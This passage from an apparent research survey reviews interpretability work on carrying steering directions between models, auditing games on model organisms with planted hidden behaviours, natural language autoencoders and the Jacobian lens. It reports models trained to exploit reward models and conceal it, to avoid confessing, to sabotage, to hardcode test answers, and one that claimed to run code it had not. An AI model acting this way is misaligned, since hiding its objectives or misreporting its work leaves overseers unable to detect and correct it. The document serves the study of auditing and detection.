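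c = √(Σ(aᵢsᵢ/(sᵢ + λ))²) / √(Σaᵢ²).

For instance, a tool might have components of 0.8 and 0.6 along two axes. If the prompts vary widely along the first axis and not at all along the second, only the first component counts, and c = 0.8.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

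sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With κ = 1, a score of 0.8 allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, and a score of 0.995, the average for refusal with task prompts, allows about 6.

Refusal runs with coverage (c) of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Over all the runs, the rank correlation between coverage and success was about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Much of this correlation comes from comparing good training sets with bad ones. When the team trained the map only on ordinary questions, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do well on refusal (ρ = −0.05). Coverage is therefore useful for choosing prompts but not for choosing models.

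### Where transfer fails

A map fitted on one subject, such as maths or medicine, usually predicted activations on another subject worse than guessing the average. Even fitting on the right subject may not be enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%, with an interval that included zero. The correctness direction operates on a question followed by a possible answer, but the ordinary questions were given without answers.

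Small source models were also less reliable on ARC, even with task prompts. In Phi-3-mini, carried directions meant to remove refusal recovered only 4% to 13% of the effect. Phi-3-mini's own direction also failed when the team built it, like the carried ones, from activations rescaled to the same length, so the map did not cause the failure.

Armstrong and colleagues report that model family made little difference to refusal once the map included task prompts. By contrast, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports one set of tests in which a refusal direction from a small Llama model worked far better in larger Llama models than in Qwen models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal of 20 model pairs in which carried directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, which was not statistically significantly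 different from the baseline's 65.7%. Differences in the maps and their training prompts might explain the disagreement, but no outside team has yet tested the 110-pair result.

Armstrong and colleagues also overclaim when they say that successful transfer shows that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models. The map is fitted to the target's activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the target's own refusal direction can be built from those same activations. A source model would only need to distinguish harmful from harmless requests for the map to translate that distinction. One source, Mistral-7B, refused just 9% of harmful requests, and its own direction had little effect on it. Directions from Mistral still worked in the other models, since no run with the full set of task prompts recovered less than 67%. The map may therefore transfer the difference between harmful and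 harmless requests rather than the mechanism that turns it into a refusal.

Transferring a refusal direction doesn't save labour either, because 16 requests of each kind are enough to build one in the target model, with 97% recovery. Transferring the other tools is more useful. For example, a sentiment probe transferred using ten unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target model from ten labelled reviews.

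### How a direction can carry over when the latents don't

It may seem odd that a direction can survive a move to another model when an SAE's latents often don't survive a new seed on the same model. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose one SAE has three latents with the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1),

and another has

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no matching latents. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and the direction (1, 1, 1) is the sum of the three latents in either set. If a researcher found (1, 1, 1) by comparing two groups of prompts, the result would not depend on which SAE had been trained.

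Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the latents that rarely reappeared in other SAEs still spanned similar spaces across seeds. They also built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The artificial case is more extreme than the real one. Its unstable latents share 2 of 32 dimensions, while those in GPT-2 spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap between seeds is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes may explain some of the instability. In their tests, removing unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents, so much of what differs between seeds has little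 effect on the model's predictions.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence across models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired latents from different models that were active on the same tokens. The distances and angles among the latents in one model resembled those among their partners in the other more closely than random pairing would produce. However, the team dropped pairs with no top words in common and pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and the second filter raised the similarity scores considerably. The result therefore applies only to latents with recognisable counterparts in the other model.

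Armstrong and colleagues did not try to move SAE latents or circuits. One could test this explanation directly by sending stable and unstable latents through the same map and comparing how well each kind works in the target.

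## Testing auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

Armstrong and colleagues chose a target in advance, such as refusal or sentiment, for each tool they carried between models. A developer checking a new model before release often has no such target, because the worrying behaviour may be one nobody has thought of. Researchers use *auditing games* to test whether interpretability tools help in this situation. One party trains a model, called a *model organism*, to have a hidden behaviour. Another party, either a team of people or an AI agent, investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. If investigators find the behaviour more often with a tool than without it, the tool is useful for at least this kind of audit.

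### The first blind audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known auditing game with human teams. Its model organism was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The training data included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which supposedly lists 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

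Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered what it was. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the successful early audits of this model relied crucially on access to its training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

People can audit a model with a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data, which included the invented documents, but they failed with an SAE trained on data without them. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting agents search for text that revealed the planted behaviour.

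An auditing game can measure false alarms only if some of its models are harmless. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models among its five. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but two models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. An auditor who wrongly flags a third of harmless models would still clear both 44% of the time. The result is also limited because the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

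### AuditBench

A tool might succeed on one model organism because of some peculiarity in how its makers trained it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 target models covering 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others are rarer, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The main versions are based on Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

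The team planted each behaviour in two ways:

- *Transcripts.* The model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Synthetic documents.* The model trains on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. It learns from descriptions of the behaviour instead of examples.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. The team therefore collected prompts that produced confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers to reveal nothing. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers. KTO also penalises the original confessions, and it produced models that confess less. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there are 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

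The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rate measures how often the ten guesses include a correct one. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 set-ups.

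Seven of the 12 extra tools use only the target's inputs and outputs. *Prefilling* forces the target to begin its answer with words the agent chooses. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message, and *text completion* makes it continue plain text with no chat format. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and passes all the results to the agent. The seventh tool supplies conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor.

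The other five tools use the target's activations. They are an SAE, two kinds of steering, the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into predicted tokens, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

| Set-up | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
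| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals, though some tools that do were helpful in particular cases. On one model, the auditor found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But the team had developed its tools on this model and 11 others, and the auditor found the behaviour in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling, which does not use internals.

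### Results that depend on the training recipe

The average effect of the five activation-based tools changed with the way the team had trained the target:

| Planted through | Trained not to confess by | Change from chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

A benchmark built only from the first kind of model would have shown that looking inside a model helps. On transcript-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. The evidence that tools do harm on these models is weaker than the evidence that they don't help much, because each tool's rate on one kind of model comes from 224 runs, which gives a difference like the last one in the table a standard error of up to about 3 points.

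The best tool also depended on the training recipe. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on transcript-trained models. The gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write something similar when it continues plain text. A model whose bad behaviour came from ordinary training would have no such documents to reproduce.

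Some of the drop may come from how the team developed the tools. All 12 development models had been trained with SFT to avoid confessing, so the KTO results show how the tools perform on a new kind of model, which many of the SFT results do not. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditing tools need testing on several kinds of target, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future model with a real problem.

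### Evidence that agents did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues first used a quicker test to check whether each tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed did not always help the agent, and they call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that agents often didn't use a tool they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, they never used it. Agents with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably exposed. The scaffolding helped largely by doing work the agents could have done themselves.

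Tools also distracted agents from better approaches. The agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 when it had Petri's conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs they used the questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. But for models that defer to mistaken users, Petri raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

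In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. One target cheated by hardcoding test answers in its code. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles.

An auditing score therefore measures the tool and its user together. A low score in AuditBench counts against a claim that the tool is ready to use, but it does not show that the SAE's output contains nothing useful, because a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same SAE.

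### Checking the model organisms

Training a model to misbehave can also damage it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking a model organism against the model it came from in three respects:

- *Behaviour.* The model should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- *Capability.* It should keep its general knowledge, measured with a multiple-choice test called MMLU, and its quality as a chatbot, measured with MT-Bench.
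- *Naturalness.* A judge should not be able to tell its written reasoning from the original model's. The average change in its activations on unrelated text should not give the behaviour away.

According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier collections reported only some of these, and AuditBench reported only the first. This is slightly unfair to AuditBench, which also describes checks for lost instruction-following in an appendix.

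Wang and colleagues retested 80 models from *Pando*, a benchmark of models that follow a known decision rule. These models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat score but only 46.7% of its natural reasoning score. They then planted the same rules again using DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and both scores recovered significantly. The logit lens also became better at helping an agent recover the rule in cases where general knowledge and chat quality improved most. In a second collection of 19 models, success with the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality.

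This suggests that a damaged model organism can make a tool look worse than it is. A model organism could also make a tool look better than it is, because training on synthetic documents left traces of the planted subject in the activations. The evidence mostly concerns the logit lens, one of nine tools tested on *Pando*, and the 19 models contain just three behaviours. Neither analysis shows that the damage itself caused the tool to fail.

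Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT, followed by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained).

Setting q to 1 keeps the full planted behaviour and any damage, while setting it to 0 restores the original model. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour with less damage. The team also built medical models with planted biases, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. An auditing agent's success at finding these biases again varied with the validation scores.

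If a model organism hardly shows its planted behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it is weak evidence against the auditor's tools. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened for this problem in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, when they used the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. They set in advance how clearly a model had to show its behaviour compared with ordinary Qwen, and used seven models that met this standard. The main AuditBench results use the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

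### Natural language autoencoders on their makers' test

The developers of a new tool usually run the first audit with it themselves. In a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), one language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the tool at Anthropic, found that many details in the descriptions are false.

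The team tested NLAs on the model that exploits reward models. Agents with an NLA could find the objective without access to the training data, which the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. NLAs also improved success when agents could search all the training data, but gave no benefit when agents could search only the first stage, because a simple search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

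Nearly every part of this test was in-house. The NLA paper and the original audit share at least five authors. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it lacked knowledge of the earlier game. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the reports using a rubric that the team adjusted until the scores agreed with those of two authors on 22 reports. The team also added a clause to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the older rubric had undervalued. This correction is reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence. Reporting the scores under both rubrics would show how much the added clause affected the results.

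The choice of layer is a bigger concern. The team trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study of this same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained two thirds of the way through, the depth the team used for its general evaluations, named some of the model's quirks but did not mention reward models. The result shows that the information can be read from the activations, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, so it probably overstates how easily they would find it.

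### What outsiders have found with the released tools

Anthropic released NLAs for several open models, so other teams could test them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark did so in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used 20 versions of each of four open models, each version trained to conceal a secret word. For each version, they subtracted the original model's activation from the trained version's activation on the same prompt and gave the difference to the NLA. The NLA's descriptions included most of the 20 secret words.

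They also tested NLAs on models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. NLAs did better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but not as well as the best existing methods for comparing two models. This is outside support for NLAs, but for a different use, because subtracting one model's activations from the other's requires the model from before the suspicious training and removes much of what the two models have in common. No outside team seems to have published a test of NLAs on AuditBench.

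*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in enough detail to expose a false description. The NLA's second model rebuilt the activation from each of two descriptions, and the test measured which result was closer to the original. The NLA's own description gave the closer result in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the NLA's own description was closer only 60.2% of the time (35 comparisons, standard error 6.7 points), which is not clearly better than guessing. The test covered one released NLA and only claims about the text of a conversation. If the results hold more widely, auditors can trust an NLA for the general subject of an activation but should check every detail.

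### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The main objection to auditing games is that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that the average change in activations after such training can reveal the subject of that training, even when the model is reading unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a problem emerged gradually.

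The best evidence for this objection comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary models and used experiments to find its causes. Auditing tools can be checked against these causes without planting any behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

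An agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the agent's predictions for Gemma or Qwen3 8B. The result was the same with three families of predicting model. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Several of the researchers had helped develop NLAs, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

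Besides whether someone planted the behaviour, the two kinds of test differ in what the agent has to do. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover what is wrong. In this test, it already knew the behaviour and had to judge a proposed cause, often with good clues in the conversation. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A tool that is poor at explaining causes could still be good at drawing attention to something unexpected.

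Defenders of planted behaviours can also point out that no tool gave a clear improvement on the hardest AuditBench models, so planted behaviours evidently aren't always easy to find. Experimenters who plant a behaviour also know what an auditor should report, whereas in an ordinary model they can't count the problems that everybody missed. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie serve the same purpose in testing lie detectors.

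Auditing tools have also succeeded on ordinary models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers. They later found such examples. This is good evidence that the tool can suggest a correct explanation, but a few chosen cases do not show how often its suggestions are wrong.

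Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this more systematically on ordinary Qwen3 8B. In one test, they marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and used NLAs to determine whether the mark caused the model's mistake. They checked the result by removing the mark. NLAs improved on this test during the first 100 of 500 training steps and then stopped improving. On two other tests, they got worse with further training even though they rebuilt activations more accurately. Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper, so these results aren't fully independent either.

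Kane and colleagues tested one method on both planted and natural behaviours. They train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model learns faster if it already has the behaviour in hidden form. The method separated all seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, Qwen3.6's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. Training 5% of the weights produced 64% of the score that training all of them did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in this model.

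The comparison is slightly unfair because developers train models hard against recommending drugs, which alone could slow the learning. Tests on Gemma avoid this problem by using harmless comparisons, such as answering in Greek. Gemma also needed fewer weights to learn its known behaviour, expressing distress, than to learn these. The method still requires an auditor to guess the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

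## Replication by outside teams

Kane and colleagues tested their own method. Outside teams can repeat such an experiment most directly on the original model, but companies such as Anthropic keep their models' weights private.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, shows how much outsiders can learn under that restriction. Anthropic announced it in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, which claims that language models have a workspace with functions similar to one proposed in neuroscience. According to the neuroscientific theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Anthropic takes no position on whether language models have experiences.

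### How the Jacobian lens works

The J-lens refines the logit lens, one of the tools tested in AuditBench. Before it converts a middle layer's activation into tokens, it corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to the activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the steps:

1. For an activation h at some layer, calculate how much a tiny change in each of its entries would change each entry of the final-layer activations, at the same token and at all later ones. This table of rates is a Jacobian.
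2. Average the Jacobians over many tokens and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply any new activation by J and convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does after its last layer: scores = W · norm(Jh). Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the model's own matrix for turning activations into token scores.
4. Read off the tokens with the highest scores.

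If J is the identity matrix, Jh equals h and the J-lens becomes the logit lens. Averaging over prompts is meant to pick out words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, regardless of what it is about to output in this text.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. The *J-space* is the set of activations that can be made by adding up a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

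Researchers can also use the lens to edit activations. A swap measures how much of an activation lies along two J-lens vectors, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "spider" in its J-space, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

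The "spider" vector might contain a little of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the number, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

Two other results seemed to show the same kind of step-by-step thinking. When Claude completed a couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

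### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. Anthropic invited him to review the paper and gave him an advance draft. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and reported the results in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026). They averaged over 25 prompts, which Anthropic's tests suggested would be enough, instead of 1,000. They also had to write new test questions suited to a weaker model.

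| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is thinking of, to change what it names | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind while it copies unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Dividing the layers into distinct blocks | Four or five bands, less clean than Claude's three blocks |
| Reading and swapping English intermediates in multilingual tasks | Replicated |
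| Reading a concept from text with typos | Replicated |
| Reading associated concepts | Poor scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Swapping the intermediate step in a chain of facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda defends the poor association scores by arguing that his dataset accepted only one answer when several were reasonable. In the examples he read, relevant words ranked much higher than irrelevant ones. His argument is plausible, but he made it after seeing the scores, so results on a new dataset with several accepted answers would be better evidence.

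The chain-of-facts result is more important than "weak" suggests. The main evidence that the lens had found a separate step on Claude was the difference between swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer, and that evidence is missing on Qwen. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and used pairs that are too closely related. The model might represent "Paris" roughly as "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, so swapping France for another country would also swap part of the answer. Harder questions with less closely related answers, such as the one about the spider's legs, could test this explanation.

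Nanda says the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen's weaker abilities. The arithmetic failure may also be due to Qwen's vocabulary. Many models split numbers into single digits, and if Qwen does, the lens has no vector for 21 or 42. Swaps of number words worked poorly even on Claude. The poetry failure resembles Jacopin's result on smaller models, although Hanna and Ameisen did find rhyme planning in Qwen3.

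Nanda says that he replicated the paper's "core claims". Anthropic describes his work more modestly, as a replication of "some of our findings", in its introduction to the invited reviews collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's description fits the table better. Poetry and arithmetic were among the Claude experiments that Nanda found hardest to explain away, and neither worked on Qwen. His confidence that models have a working memory for intermediate steps therefore rests largely on Anthropic's in-house results, and he says he already suspected that they had one.

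He reports his failures plainly, so the invitation and advance draft don't seem to have led him to hide anything. But Anthropic chose the reviewers, and some of them influenced the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, describe several rounds of discussion with one of its authors as it changed, partly in response to their questions. These reviews are best read as informed outside opinions on a paper that some of the reviewers helped improve.

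Nanda's team also discovered that Qwen's J-space often contained Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. For example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with advice about nutrition. The team used only two prompts of each type, chosen because the tokens were prominent in them. Removing the tokens without steering against them had little effect. Nanda calls the result preliminary. Like Anthropic's, it is an in-house result, and nobody outside his team has yet reported testing it.

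### Smaller models and a different test

Other people could try the lens because it takes few resources to build. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. The most detailed informal replication is *JLence*, a personal code repository covering four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that five of six main findings reproduced.

One of the five claims is that a single swap can change the answers to many questions. On Claude, swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the intended answers in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. In *JLence*, swapping France for China changed the capital, language, continent and currency that the models gave for France. The repository also includes a control that applies the same swap to a question about Germany. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered "Berlin", but the largest Gemma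 model switched to "Beijing", with a probability of 0.72. The swap in Gemma replaced something like "European country" with "China", so counting Gemma's result as a full success is too generous.

The finding *JLence* could not reproduce is central to the workspace claim. On Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named when asked about a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the J-space handles deliberate tasks but not routine ones. On Gemma, the same kind of swap made the model continue in French.

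*JLence* also compared deleting parts of the J-space with deleting random directions. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6% with the J-space directions removed and by 31.8% with random ones removed, which the repository's author counts as no real difference. But on routine tasks, performance fell by 17.4% and 42.9% respectively. Removing the J-space directions harmed reasoning more than routine tasks, as the workspace claim predicts, while removing random directions did the opposite. This is weak evidence, from one model and a cruder method than Anthropic's, but it is less negative than the author's verdict.

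A self-described beginner reported a more complete failure in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026). On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and on GPT-2 medium it did no better. The implementation passed sensible checks, including one that set J to the identity matrix and recovered the logit lens exactly.

The test scored each lens mainly on how highly it ranked the word the model was about to output. Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens to reveal words that the model is using but may not output next, so a good J-lens could lose on this measure. The J-lens also lost on the beginner's second measure, which covered words up to five tokens ahead. That measure is closer to the original claim, but the next few words of ordinary text are often not intermediate steps in anything.

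*MicroLens* (2026) shows that which lens works better depends on the task. On Gemma 3 4B, the logit lens was better for pushing the model towards a chosen answer, succeeding for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onwards. The J-lens did not reach that rate until layer 28. For swapping facts, the J-lens was significantly better, and the logit lens succeeded on only 2% and 16% of items in two comparisons. The GPT-2 result is therefore fair evidence that the J-lens is worse at predicting the next word in small models, but it is little evidence about whether the J-lens can find intermediate steps.

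### Hoel's objection to the workspace

Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, makes a different kind of criticism in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). The J-lens selects directions by how much they affect what the model says. Hoel argues that it is therefore unsurprising that Anthropic found these directions to be available for speech, and that reasoning and flexible use follow almost automatically. He thinks this reduces the workspace theory to a definition that no experiment could contradict.

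Gurnee and colleagues have a partial answer. They found directions for unspoken intermediate steps by comparing average activations instead of using the J-lens, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. This result was not guaranteed by definition, but some advantage for the inside part was to be expected because the J-lens tends to pick out directions with strong effects on the output.

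In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that the lens tends to pick out directions whose effects build up consistently through the network. They argue that this tendency explains earlier results with the lens, which is a more modest reading of those results, and they take no position on whether such directions form a global workspace.

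Hoel accepts that one part of Anthropic's claim is falsifiable. In the main figure for Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three sharp blocks: early layers that process the input, middle layers that form the workspace and late layers that prepare the output. The figure uses CKA, a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same set of concepts. Because the J-lens is computed separately for each layer, the method does not force neighbouring layers to form blocks.

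Hoel cites another person's analysis of open models, which found no such sharp blocks. He says that it is not an exact replication and that Anthropic has not released enough details for one. He also quotes Anthropic's statement that the change between blocks is more gradual in some models and that skipping layers makes it look sharper. The paper mostly shows 25 evenly spaced layers, so a change that takes three layers could look like a sudden jump.

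Nanda found four or five blurred bands on Qwen, which is consistent with this. He and Hoel agree on much of the evidence but interpret it differently. Nanda cares mainly about whether models store intermediate steps in directions that outsiders can read, which does not require sharp blocks. Hoel thinks the blocks are nearly the only part of the workspace claim with real content. Both positions are reasonable, but the evidence from open models clearly favours the narrower claim about intermediate steps over the claim that all language models share a three-part structure.

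A random-network control would make the layer comparisons more informative. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used one when comparing J-lens vectors across ten models. In late layers, the average CKA between model families was 0.78, and it was still 0.57 when the researchers randomised all the layers between the embeddings and the output. Much of the agreement therefore came from the trained output matrix, which the J-lens includes by design. The same control within a single model would show how much of the block structure the middle layers create.

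### What open models can show about Claude

Building a J-lens requires a model's weights, so only Anthropic can build one for Claude. Outside teams can test open models such as Qwen, but the results can neither confirm nor refute a claim about Sonnet 4.5. They do bear directly on the broader claim in the paper's title, which is about "language models" in general.

Every failure so far could be blamed on the size of the models tested. *JLence* suggests that the selective effects appear only in much larger models, and Nanda suggests something similar about poetry and arithmetic. Outside teams can test this explanation, unlike the claims about Claude. Nanda's team built a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight GPUs, and it seemed to work reasonably well. If the failed experiments also fail on models that large, size will be a much less convincing explanation.

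Anthropic could help explain why Nanda's team found no planned rhymes in Qwen 3.6 27B by running its original code on that model. If Anthropic found none either, the model would probably be the reason, but if it did find them, Nanda's team probably made a mistake. To test claims about Claude itself, outsiders could write new prompts, record their predictions in advance and ask Anthropic to publish every result. Anthropic would then no longer choose the examples, though readers would still have to trust it to run the tests honestly.

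### Reproducing "Competition of Mechanisms"

When the weights, data and code are public, a replication can separate these causes. Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model's prompt contradicts a fact stored in its weights, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They reported that attention layers affect the outcome more than MLP layers do, and that a few attention heads are largely responsible.

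In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study on the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. The original team had said it kept only prompts that each model completed correctly without the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia and only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2. They also had to fix errors in the code and collect missing experiments from different versions of it.

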